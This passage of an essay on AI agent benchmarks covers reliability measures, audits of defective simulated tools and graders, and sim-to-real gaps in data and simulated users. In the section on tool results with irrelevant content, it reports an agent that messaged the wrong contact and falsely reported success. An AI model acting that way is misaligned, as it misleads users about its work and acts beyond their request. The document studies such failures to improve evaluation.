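| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% | 81.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3% | 71.5% | 31.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50.9% | 70.6% | 30.3% | 61.9% |
| Hy3 | 50.2% | 74.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
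| Seed-2.1-Pro | 47.9% | 65.3% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | 64.7% | 22.0% | 62.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.1% | 62.8% | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% | 47.7% |

Pass@3 is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts, and Pass^3 is the share that it solved all three times. The ranking depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.8 beats Grok 4.5 on average success and Pass@3, but Grok 4.5 has the higher Pass^3. Small gaps mean little with 323 tasks. Kimi-K3 leads GPT-5.5 by less than two points on average success, and its average has a margin of error of about four points.

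### What Pass@k and Pass^k show about difficulty

If a model has a probability p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. Pass^k is more relevant to an agent that changes live records unsupervised, because one bad attempt can do damage.

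Suppose Kimi-K3 had the same 73.8% chance on every task. Its Pass^3 would be 0.738³, or about 40%, and its Pass@3 would be 1 − 0.262³, or about 98%. The real figures, 58.8% and 87.6%, are much closer together. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Successes in three attempts | Tasks expected at a uniform 73.8% | Tasks observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 190 |
| 2 | 138 | 52 |
| 1 | 49 | 41 |
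| 0 | 6 | 40 |

The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Kimi-K3 solves many of them almost every time and some rarely or never. Another attempt at a task succeeds 87% of the time after a success but only 37% of the time after a failure, so retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests.

Poor reliability, which Zheng and colleagues call the central bottleneck, accounts for only about half of this model's failures. Of its 254 failed attempts, 134 were on tasks it solved at least once, and the other 120 were on the 40 tasks it never solved.

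Banerjee and colleagues found a similar pattern with customer-service tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved an average of 85.5% of tasks over three rounds and 78.2% in all three, compared with the 63% expected if every task were equally difficult. They set the randomness of the agent's output to zero where the model allowed it, which may have made the three rounds more alike.

Grading errors affect these measures too. If a grader randomly failed 5% of correct runs, a perfect agent would average 95% but have a Pass^3 of 86%. A wrong answer key fails every correct attempt at a task, so some of the 40 tasks that Kimi-K3 never solved could be faulty rather than hard.

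### How code execution changed the order

In a second version of the test, E-Bench-Code, the solver can write Python that calls the public tools as functions, though it still has no SQL access. This narrows the tool gap but not the information gap. The solver can loop over 38 songs in one step, for example, but must still find out which songs they are.

Every model improved, and the average across all 11 rose from 54.6% to 63.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 12 points and moved from third place to first. Hy3 rose from seventh to fifth. The agents also took 9.9 turns per task instead of 14.9, and the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 fell from $3.40 to $0.83 per task.

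Gemini 3.5 Flash appears to have gained the most, rising from 42.6% to 62.5% and from ninth place to sixth. However, Zheng and colleagues' cost table lists its score with code as 59.1%, which would put it eighth.

Their Pass^3 figures with code, which reach 68.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, also need care because most of them correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 284, while the averages fit all 323. A content filter blocked some tasks for a twelfth model, Muse-Spark-1.1, so Zheng and colleagues rescored every model on the 265 tasks that Muse-Spark-1.1 could complete in both versions. On this fixed set, which gives a fairer comparison, code raised Claude Opus 4.8's Pass^3 from 52.5% to 66.0% and Kimi-K3's from 56.6% to 63.8%, so the improvement in reliability is real.

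Code helped most on tasks that involve filtering records or collecting complete data, where scores rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores rose by 7.6 points on tasks that depend on an exact limit. This fits Zheng and colleagues' view that code helps more with computation than with judgement, but the difference is modest and many tasks belong to several categories.

Testers should give the agent the same interface it will have in use. A company that plans to let its agent run code would get the wrong ranking from the basic version.

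### How far to trust the tasks

E-Bench's validators had SQL access, so their agreement does not show that the tasks can be solved with the public tools alone. For example, if `list_meetings` returned titles and times but no participants, the validators could still reproduce the answer key by reading the participants table, but a solver using only the public tools could not find out whom to invite.

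*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* describes a stricter check. For each task, a model writes a program that must complete it using the agent's own tools. If s₀ is the starting state, s* the state after the program runs and v the task's checking code, the pipeline requires:

v(s₀) = 0 and v(s*) = 1

The check must fail before the task is done and pass afterward, which also catches a grader that accepts an unchanged database. But the model that writes the program can see identifiers that are hidden from the agent, so the program may show that the tools can book R3 for E4, E9 and E12 without showing that an agent could discover those identifiers.

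*MAC-Bench* reports a similar test, in which the reference solutions for business tasks use the public tools. All 48 reference solutions passed, including those for software tasks, and none of the untouched starting states did.

*Agent-World* has an ordinary agent attempt each task five times and keeps the task only if at least two attempts succeed. Passing this filter is good evidence that a task is possible, but the filter also removes possible tasks that are too hard for that agent.

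E-Bench's results show that most of its tasks can be solved, which its validators do not fully establish. Kimi-K3 solved 283 tasks at least once with only the public tools, so at most 40 (12%) could be impossible. The true number may be lower, since other models could have solved some of those 40.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tasks and was also one of the three validators, so if it agreed with its own key, only one of the other two had to agree. GPT-5.5 was both a validator and a contestant, and two other contestants, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, are closely related to the other validators. The filter could therefore favour requests that these model families interpret in the same way. The ranking shows no obvious sign of this, as Kimi-K3 came first without a relative among the validators and GLM-5.2 came fifth. Measuring the effect would require a second set of tasks, written and validated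 by other models.

Zheng and colleagues keep the tasks and environments private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the 40 tasks that Kimi-K3 failed for ambiguous requests or wrong answer keys. Because the filters removed easy tasks, Kimi-K3's 73.8% score does not estimate how often it would succeed at ordinary requests to a booking system.

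## Tools and graders that do not do what they say

A score from a simulated environment is valid only if the tools work as described. Suppose `create_meeting` returns the meeting ID M22 but stores nothing. A grader that checks the database will fail an agent that did everything right, while one that checks only the transcript will pass the agent even though no meeting was saved. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the tool has the same fault every time.

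Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested this assumption on 34 state-changing tools from four benchmarks:

- MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records
- τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench
- AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions planted in tool results
- MM-ToolSandbox, for agents that handle images as well as text.

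An audit of four released research benchmarks confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader. None of the benchmarks came from a generation pipeline like Agent World Model, so the audit shows what can go wrong in a simulated tool but doesn't measure how often such defects occur in generated code.

### Updates that never happen

The most serious case is MedAgentBench. When an agent sends an update to a patient's record, the benchmark's code checks that the request is readable and replies that it accepted and executed the request, but it never updates the record. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but neither the prompt nor the tool descriptions mention it to the agent.

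The grader then treats the success message as evidence that the update happened. Of the benchmark's 300 tasks, 150 require an action. For 60 of these, the grader reads only the transcript. For the other 90, it also consults the stored records, but it still judges the update from the transcript and never checks whether the record changed.

The published success rates on action tasks, from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure only whether the agent sent the expected request, which is less than the name "success rate" suggests. The missing update could also penalise cautious agents, because an agent that read the record back to check its work would find the old values and might reasonably send the update again or report a failure.

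### From a description to a contract

To test a tool, Bellibatlu and colleagues turn its advertised text into a contract, a list of conditions that a program can check. The conditions cover what must be true before a call, what the call should change or leave alone, which arguments should make a difference, and how the tool signals success. A person or a language model writes each condition. A separate program checks that any text quoted to support a condition appears where the contract cites it.

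For example, τ²-bench's telecom domain has a tool called `refuel_data`, which adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its description states that the line must be active. In plain words, the contract entry is:

```text
source:     "Line status must be Active"
condition:  the line named in the call is active
otherwise:  the tool returns an error and changes nothing
```

The checker then makes real calls and compares the state before and after each one:

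```text
start a fresh environment
before = a snapshot of the state
result = the tool's response to a chosen call
after  = a second snapshot
compare before, after and result with the contract
```

It chooses some calls that meet the conditions and some that break them. For `refuel_data`, it requested 40 GB for a suspended line, L1009. The tool should have refused, but the line's added data rose from 0 to 40 GB, the customer received a draft bill for $80, and the tool reported success. Someone had commented out the code that should have enforced the rule.

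### Six kinds of defect

The audit defines six classes of defect, each by a rule that the checker can apply:

| Class | Rule | Example in the meeting world |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success without making the change | `create_meeting` returns M22 but adds no row |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool accepts a call that it should reject | It books R2 while M18 is still there |
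| Ignored argument | A value that should matter makes no difference to the state | Every meeting lasts an hour, whatever `end` says |
| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the advertised changes but not all | A cancellation tool deletes the meeting but leaves the room marked as busy |
| Invariant break | Valid calls lead to a state that should be impossible | After several bookings and changes, R3 holds two meetings at once |
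| Reset leak | A reset does not restore the starting state | M22 is still there when the next run begins |

Bellibatlu and colleagues found the first four in the benchmarks. They saw the last two only when they planted such defects themselves.

Some of the defects come from ordinary coding habits. AgentDojo's banking tool for changing a scheduled payment has an optional `recurring` argument, which it handles roughly like this:

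```python
if recurring:
    payment.recurring = recurring
```

Python skips the second line when `recurring` is false, so an agent can make a payment recurring but cannot stop it from recurring. Either way, the tool reports that it updated the payment. AgentDojo's car-rental tool omits the end time from the stored booking but includes it in the success message, so the agent has no reason to suspect a problem.

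Later, the team audited the rest of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools. At least five of the 25 don't do what their descriptions say. For example, one calendar tool's description says that a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but both of the tools that list events still return it. Three more tools crashed the checker. The description of one of these says it emails new participants, but its code shows that it has no access to an inbox. Including this tool, found by reading the code, would bring the count to six.

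The 20% rate applies only to AgentDojo. The team audited MedAgentBench and τ²-bench because it already knew they had defects, so a rate pooled across all four benchmarks would not be meaningful.

### When a simplification is harmless

Simulated tools are simpler than real ones, so an auditor needs a way to separate a reasonable shortcut from a defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplification as harmless only if the agent is told about it in the interface. A note in a research paper or a comment in the code doesn't count.

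τ²-bench's airline domain shows how this works. Cancelling a reservation doesn't return the seats to the flight, and the code writes "Seats release not implemented!!!" to a log that the agent never sees. The audit counts this as a defect, though a less prominent one because the evidence for the missing step comes from the maintainers' notes. Another airline tool puts off updating the flight database, but no description promises that update, so the audit doesn't count it.

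I think this is the right rule for deciding whether a test is fair to the agent, since the agent can only act on what it has been told. But the audit treats correcting the description and correcting the code as equally good, which isn't always true. Deleting the "must be Active" rule from `refuel_data` would leave a usable tool with a more generous policy. Telling MedAgentBench's agents that their updates aren't saved would reveal that the hospital is fake, and the score still wouldn't show whether a record had changed. Storing the update would be better in that case.

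A tool can disclose what it does and still be unrealistic. A booking tool that openly allowed double-booking would satisfy the disclosure rule but be a poor stand-in for a product that forbids double-booking.

### Exposed, reached and changed

A defect in a tool doesn't necessarily affect any score. A task is *exposed* if its grader reads data that the defect could corrupt. A run *reaches* the defect if it makes the call that goes wrong. The *verdict changes* if the grader would have decided differently with a correct tool. The two τ²-bench defects show how far apart these can be:

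| | Refuelling a suspended line | Cancelling without freeing seats |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 1,135 of 2,285 | 50 of 50 |
| Reference solutions that reach the defect | 0 | 0 |
| Constructed runs where the verdict changed | 1,120 of 1,120 | 0 of 6 |

The exposure figures count tasks broadly. All 50 airline tasks count as exposed only because their grader compares the entire database. The telecom figure of 2,285 includes every task in the generated file, but the τ²-bench paper evaluates only about 114 of them.

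No reference solution refuels an inactive line, so the team built runs that do. In the 1,120 telecom tasks whose reference solution calls `refuel_data`, they suspended the line just before that call and resumed it just after. The grader passed all 1,120 runs with the original tool and failed all of them with the repaired tool, because the repaired tool refused the call and the customer never received the data.

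The grader therefore scores these runs higher with the defective tool than with the repaired one. The figure of 1,120 counts the tasks that allowed such a run to be constructed, and doesn't show how often real agents take such a path. The runs also follow a fixed script, whereas a real agent that received an error from the repaired tool could resume the line and try again.

The seat defect changed no verdicts because the airline grader runs the reference solution through the same faulty tool. If the agent and the reference solution both cancel the same reservation, both databases are missing the same seats, so they match. The constructed runs added an extra booking and cancelled it, which made the database differ from the reference with either version of the tool.

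### How much the checker misses

The checker is much better at confirming a suspected defect than at finding a new one. People found seven of the eight original problems by reading the code, and a simple scan of the source found the eighth. The calendar defect was the first that the checker found by running a tool nobody had suspected.

Bellibatlu and colleagues planted 51 defects in real tools to measure what the checker misses. It caught 11 and missed 33, and the remaining seven ended in errors or could not be tested. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a relevant condition, but no test call revealed a difference in the tool's behaviour. Some of those 29 changes may have had no effect, and the others needed a call that the checker never tried.

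All 25 of the checker's alarms on planted defects were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. In one, a call set a reservation's baggage count to its existing value. Because nothing changed, the checker reported that the tool had ignored the argument.

Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a tool is correct. The 17 AgentDojo tools that passed may well contain more defects.

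### Graders that reward doing nothing

A grader can be wrong even when the tools work perfectly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist built around two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a run if and only if the run succeeded. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

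The well-known benchmark τ-bench includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty answers passes these tasks. Such an agent scores 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where a GPT-4o agent that attempted the tasks scored 35%.

It would be better to require the agent to tell the user that it can't make the change than to remove the impossible requests, which would fix the score but lose a useful test of restraint. Benchmark makers can easily find this kind of flaw by running an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues also suggest running an agent that prints the entire database, because some τ-bench tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text.

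Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured how often graders disagree with people. Three experts reviewed 496 runs, each with its full record of tool calls and results, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them:

| Benchmark | Type of grader | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (retail) | Database and text checks | 11 of 112 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 12 of 89 (13.5%) |
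| BFCL v4 | Checks of calls and simulated state | 40 of 200 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 29 of 95 (30.5%) |

Neither type of grader is clearly safer. In eight of the 11 errors on τ²-bench, the grader failed a good run, and in the other three it passed a bad one. In one of those three, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The expected database was also unchanged, so the run passed. The comparison between benchmarks is rough, because the audit used one model on τ²-bench and a different one on the other three benchmarks.

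In 23 complete runs with one model, LiveMCPBench also gave the same system scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8%. On every run, a model writes new grading criteria for each task, and a model then applies them. The agent's behaviour also varies between runs. The scores vary about as much as they would if each task independently had a 69% chance of success.

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same agent output. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit in which the model judge for MCP-Atlas did this on 72 of 500 tasks. On 47 tasks, the judge rejected a correct answer because it was worded differently.

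Programmed graders may fail in a different way, by enforcing rules nobody told the agent about. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, roughly a third of that command-line benchmark, needed repair. The most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader. One task asked the agent to optimise a query, and the grader failed any run that changed even one byte of the database file, although the instructions didn't prohibit this.

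*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks it covered, and removing those tasks changed the models' ranking. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that Sierra, the company behind τ²-bench, made substantive repairs to 29 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks in a later version but did not change the wording of the policy that agents must follow.

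These audits concentrate on tasks and graders. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the 27 defect categories from Vaghasiya and colleagues, the automated audit above and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026). None covers a tool that reports a change it didn't make.

### Audits of generated environments

The closest evidence on generated environments comes from studies with a different focus. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites that a language model had generated for training agents. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, including broken links, placeholder text and prices or names that differed from page to page. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, rising to 94.8% after automatic checks and repairs.

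That is a large improvement, but feasibility is a lower standard than correctness. A task to make a payment recurring would be feasible even with AgentDojo's faulty banking tool. The pipeline in *WorkFactory* (2026) has a similar limit, because it starts a repair only when a trial run reports a blocking defect, so tasks with lesser errors can remain in the set.

Bugs may also explain some of Agent World Model's apparent difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained three models and report that each never solved 24% to 28% of its training tasks. They interpret this as evidence that the tasks are hard. If bugs blocked the same share of these tasks as in the environments the researchers inspected, bugs could account for roughly half of the tasks each model never solved.

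Real tools don't always match their descriptions either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 public servers. Of the 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, 1,907 (11.2%) had mismatches, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the tool did. For example, one tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order immediately.

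The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues checked 200 tools that their method had passed and found five mismatches. They also checked 200 flagged tools and found eight false alarms. Applying those error rates to the whole collection gives a mismatch rate of about 13%.

A tester can reasonably include a few unreliable tools to make a simulation more realistic, as long as the defects are deliberate and the grader allows for them. An accidental defect only makes the score harder to interpret.

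### Which defects generated code is likely to share

The most likely fault is a tool that doesn't enforce its preconditions, because Agent World Model's prompt for tool code rules out most validation. The pipeline's tasks also leave out situations where the agent should refuse, so a tool that accepts everything would seldom cause trouble during generation, but it would if someone later used the same environment to test whether agents respect limits.

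Ignored arguments are probably common too. The faulty `if recurring:` pattern is a natural way to write an optional update in Python, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found it in a second AgentDojo tool, which updates a user's details. A model that writes the code for a thousand environments could repeat the pattern in many of them. The same type of mismatch also tends to recur within a public server. On the public servers with several mismatched tools, about two-thirds of the mismatches were of the server's most common type.

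Partial effects are a risk wherever one action has to undo another. Cancellation code has to reverse everything the booking did, and a model can easily omit a step when it writes the two functions separately. Foreign key checks won't detect that a room is still blocked or a seat is still marked as sold after a cancellation.

I expect phantom effects to be rarer in generated code, because most tools that write to a database exist mainly to add or change a record. They are a much greater danger with model-simulated tools. Reset leaks should also be rare when each run has its own copy of the database.

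The harm a defective tool does depends on where the answer key comes from. If a generator produces the key by calling the environment's own tools, a faulty cancellation tool will affect both the key and the agent's run, as happened in τ²-bench's airline domain. The defect then stays hidden until an agent reaches the same result by a different route. If the key comes from direct changes to the database or from separately written conditions, the agent will fail because of the tool's defect. This is unfair to the agent, but the defect is easier to find because every agent will fail the same task.

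Generated environments have one advantage for auditors, because the pipeline has already written a specification for each tool and could produce contract conditions with little extra work. *AgentOmnia* does part of this by sending a tool for repair when it doesn't behave as specified, and discarding components that are still faulty after several attempts.

When the same model writes a tool and its tests, the tests can share the tool's mistakes, and graders have a similar problem. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 agent tasks. The graders were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, and some rejected every correct solution. The models often missed these errors because they tested their graders on solutions with the same mistaken assumptions, or never checked that any correct solution passed.

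## What simulated data, tools and users leave out

A simulated environment can have correct tools and a fair grader and still be much simpler than the workplace it represents. Robotics engineers have long had this problem with robots trained in simulators. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply their definition to agents. If ψₛ(π) is the score of an agent π in simulation and ψᵣ(π) is its score on the same measure in real use, the gap is:

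G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

An agent that completes 80% of simulated bookings and 65% of real ones has a gap of 15 points. Liu, Chen and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the formal definition of an environment: observations, actions, transitions and rewards. In the meeting world, the differences might look like this:

| Part | In the simulation | In a real company |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Every employee has a different name | Two employees share the name Maria Silva, and the user asks for "Maria" |
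| Action | `create_meeting` takes a start and an end | A new version takes a start and a duration, but the agent's instructions still describe the old one |
| Transition | Every call returns a result | The server books R3, but the connection times out before the agent learns the identifier M22 |
| Reward | Success means that the expected rows are in the database | The user forgot that E12 came to Monday's review only to fix the projector, and didn't want E12 invited |

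Even a small omission, such as the timeout, can matter. If the agent retries after the timeout, the tool returns "M22 occupies R3 until Tue 11:00". An agent that takes M22 for someone else's meeting will tell the user that no room is free, although the booking exists and only the invitations are missing. The agent should call `list_meetings`, recognise its own booking and add the participants. Without the tool's overlap check, the second attempt would have created a duplicate booking.

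On the observation gap, Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a study of users who don't write in English. When a request was in Chinese, models often chose the right tool but wrote its arguments in Chinese, which the tool could not use. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. An English-only test would therefore have favoured Qwen3-Next-80B, even though it did worse than GPT-5 in Chinese.

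### Adding trouble to the tools

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 short tool-calling tasks from five older benchmarks and added 22 kinds of disturbance, one at a time. They linked each kind to a bug report from a public software project or to a published study. Then they tested 21 models and compared each one's accuracy with and without the disturbance:

| Part | What they changed | Typical drop in accuracy |
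|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors, and reworded requests or tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Action | Extra tools with the same name or a similar purpose | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | An error in response to the first call | About 30 points |
| Reward | Similar tools with different advertised prices or speeds | About 40 points |

The largest drop, in the reward tests, calls for the most caution because part of it comes from making the test harder. In these tests, the user also asks for the cheapest or fastest option, and the agent has to choose between two near-identical tools. One tool may have a name ending in "Budget" but a description that gives a higher price. Models often relied on the name, which is a real weakness, but the original request didn't require them to make this choice.

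In the transition tests, the test software blocks the agent's first call and returns an error, such as a timeout or a rate limit. The agent earns full credit for retrying with the correct call and none for giving up. This rule is fair for a brief network fault but doubtful when the error is for invalid or expired credentials, because a sensible agent might report the problem to the user. The tests also leave out the half-finished booking described above, where the first call has already changed the state.

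Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points on the transition tests. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points and Qwen3-8B lost 29.3, each with a margin of error of about seven points. However, the open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also tested whether training on disturbed tasks helps. They took ToolRL, a published training recipe for a model with three billion parameters, and replaced its clean examples with ones that had observation, action or reward disturbances. They deliberately left out transition errors:

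| | Clean training | Disturbed training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisturbed tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on all disturbed tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Drop from action disturbances | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Drop from reward disturbances | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Drop from transition errors | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The improvement on transition errors is surprising, since the model never saw any in training. Its failures suggest that it mostly became more persistent. Out of 1,194 runs with such an error, the model with clean training gave up in 380 and made a wrong call in 428. With disturbed training, it gave up in about 240 and made a wrong call in about 462. Persistence helps after a brief fault, but persisting blindly is wrong when a booking has gone through without the model seeing it.

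Most of the improvement on the reward tests came from training on reward disturbances. Training on only observation and action disturbances raised accuracy on these tests from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that also included reward disturbances raised it to 30.3%.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied failures in much longer runs in *AgentCE-Bench*. Agents fill the gaps in a grid, such as a course timetable, so that the whole grid obeys rules like a limit on the total price. In one experiment, the tools rejected each call with a probability of 10% or 30%. Scores were clearly lower at 10% and lower still at 30%, especially on tasks with many gaps or many misleading options.

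The model in this experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, normally averages 156 steps per task, so at one call per step a 10% failure rate means about 16 rejected calls. The experiment covered one model, one of the benchmark's six domains, and a single task for each combination of settings, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Real failures also tend to cluster. A server that is down for ten minutes rejects every call, and the agent has to wait or tell the user. When failures are random and independent, an immediate retry usually works.

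### Results that contain too much

A tool can work perfectly and still return things the agent doesn't need. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes a benchmark with 86 working functions and eight kinds of problems, including odd formatting rules, vague descriptions and advertisements in search results. In one conversation, a user asked for quick recipes and then for details of the fifth and seventh on the agent's list, but the agent opened two sponsored recipes instead.

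Irrelevant content of this sort lowered accuracy the most, from an average of 59.8% to 47.0% across ten models from 2025 or earlier. The paper reports a 27.3% loss, apparently calculated by dividing the 12.8-point drop by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the loss is 21%. Harmless notices, such as a tip about other functions, lowered accuracy by only about two points.

In the most worrying example, an agent hid a failure. The user had asked it to text the last person who had messaged them. The tool would not return all the messages, but its response indicated that a request for recent ones would work. The agent instead picked John Hill, the first person in the user's contacts, sent him a message and reported success. An agent has no opportunity to hide this kind of failure in an environment whose tools never reject a reasonable call.

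### Comparing synthetic tests with real records

Testers can add only the disturbances they think of. A company with records of real use can also measure how its synthetic test differs from those records. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that compares two sets of traces (records of users' requests and the agent's tool calls and replies) and measures three properties.

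*Validity* is the share of traces in which the tool calls or final answer do what the user asked. A language model judges this unless the tester supplies a programmed check.

*Fidelity* is the similarity between the synthetic traces and the real ones. One measure compares how often each tool appears. If tool i receives a share pᵢ of the calls in the real traces and qᵢ in the synthetic ones, the distance between them is:

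TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose half the real calls in the meeting world go to `list_meetings`, 20% each to `search_rooms` and `add_participant`, and 10% to `create_meeting`. A synthetic set that called all four tools equally often would have a distance of ½ × (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no tools in common.

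Other fidelity measures compare the number of calls per trace and the order in which tools are called. For text, *precision* is the share of synthetic examples that closely resemble a real one, and *recall* is the share of real examples that closely resemble a synthetic one. The framework can also run several agents on the real and synthetic sets and compare their success rates and ranking.

*Diversity* can be measured without real data. One measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct traces a set contains. For a hundred traces, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they have nothing in common. Another measure calculates how evenly the traces cover categories the tester chose.

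To see what each measure detects, Wang, Maddi and colleagues used existing benchmarks as the "real" data and planted flaws in copies of them:

| Planted flaw | Measures that detect it | Measures that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments that don't fit the request | Validity | The share of calls to each tool |
| Requests reworded until they no longer resemble real ones | Precision | Diversity, which rises, and the ranking of agents, which hardly changes |
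| One task repeated many times | Recall and diversity | Precision, which stays near perfect |

Improving one property of a dataset can worsen another. In a case study with conversations about tourist attractions, researchers removed most of the examples from some categories, which left a diversity score of 0.48. Swapping keywords to fill those categories raised diversity to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because a request about sport might now lead to a question about museums. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o-mini worked better, with diversity at 0.70, validity at 0.99 and fidelity at 0.94.

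The ranking measure is easy to satisfy in these experiments because the three agents ran on models with about one, four and eight billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test would put them in the same order. A situation that arises in one trace in a thousand also barely affects an average distance, even if it is the one in which an agent pays a supplier twice.

SynAE also doesn't yet cover interactive environments. For the meeting agent, it could show that the real traces contain more repeated calls than the synthetic ones, but someone would have to read the traces to find out that timeouts caused the repetition.

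### People who play the user, and models that do

Many benchmarks also have a language model play the user. The model gets private instructions on what to ask for and answers the agent's questions until the conversation ends. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in every τ-bench task. The same agent, running on GPT-5.2, then served 31 simulated users.

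The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when the users were people and in up to 77.8% when a model simulated them. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. They tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A real employee might type "can you set up that follow-up for tuesday", leaving the agent to ask which meeting and what time.

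Real people also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. An agent can therefore ask ten unnecessary questions without losing the customer.

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Switching the user model changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Two published scores that differ by less than this are hard to compare unless the same model played the user in both.

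Instructing simulated users to act more naturally has had mixed results. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) drew 7,275 profiles of real users' behaviour from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Simulated users with no special guidance matched the real users' style only 6% to 8% of the time. Handwritten instructions made the models exaggerate the behaviour, and the same instruction had much stronger effects on some models than on others. A prompt that Zhou, Sun and colleagues based on their own findings made some habits more lifelike but lowered overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

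*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows how fixing one statistic can leave others wrong. Real WildChat users averaged 4.3 turns and 113 words per turn. A model given a personality and a goal averaged 7.9 turns and 75 words per turn. One version with a limit on length averaged 4.5 turns, but only 92 words per turn.

Other studies are more encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulated users with people on 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. When the simulators had profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is good enough for a rough comparison of assistants, though neither task involves an agent changing records in a company's database.

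Training can also make a simulator much more convincing. *TRACER* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to play the user. Annotators saw pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to pick out the real one. They were right over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the trained model did.

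This result seems to conflict with Zhou, Sun and colleagues' finding that specialised simulators did poorly. The best of the four they tried scored 67.2 on their index, compared with 76.0 for the best general model and 92.7 when people were compared with other people. But the studies used different simulators and tested them differently. A simulated user in τ-bench has to follow complicated private instructions, which the four specialised models struggled with, while TRACER's annotators judged whether a conversation looked human.

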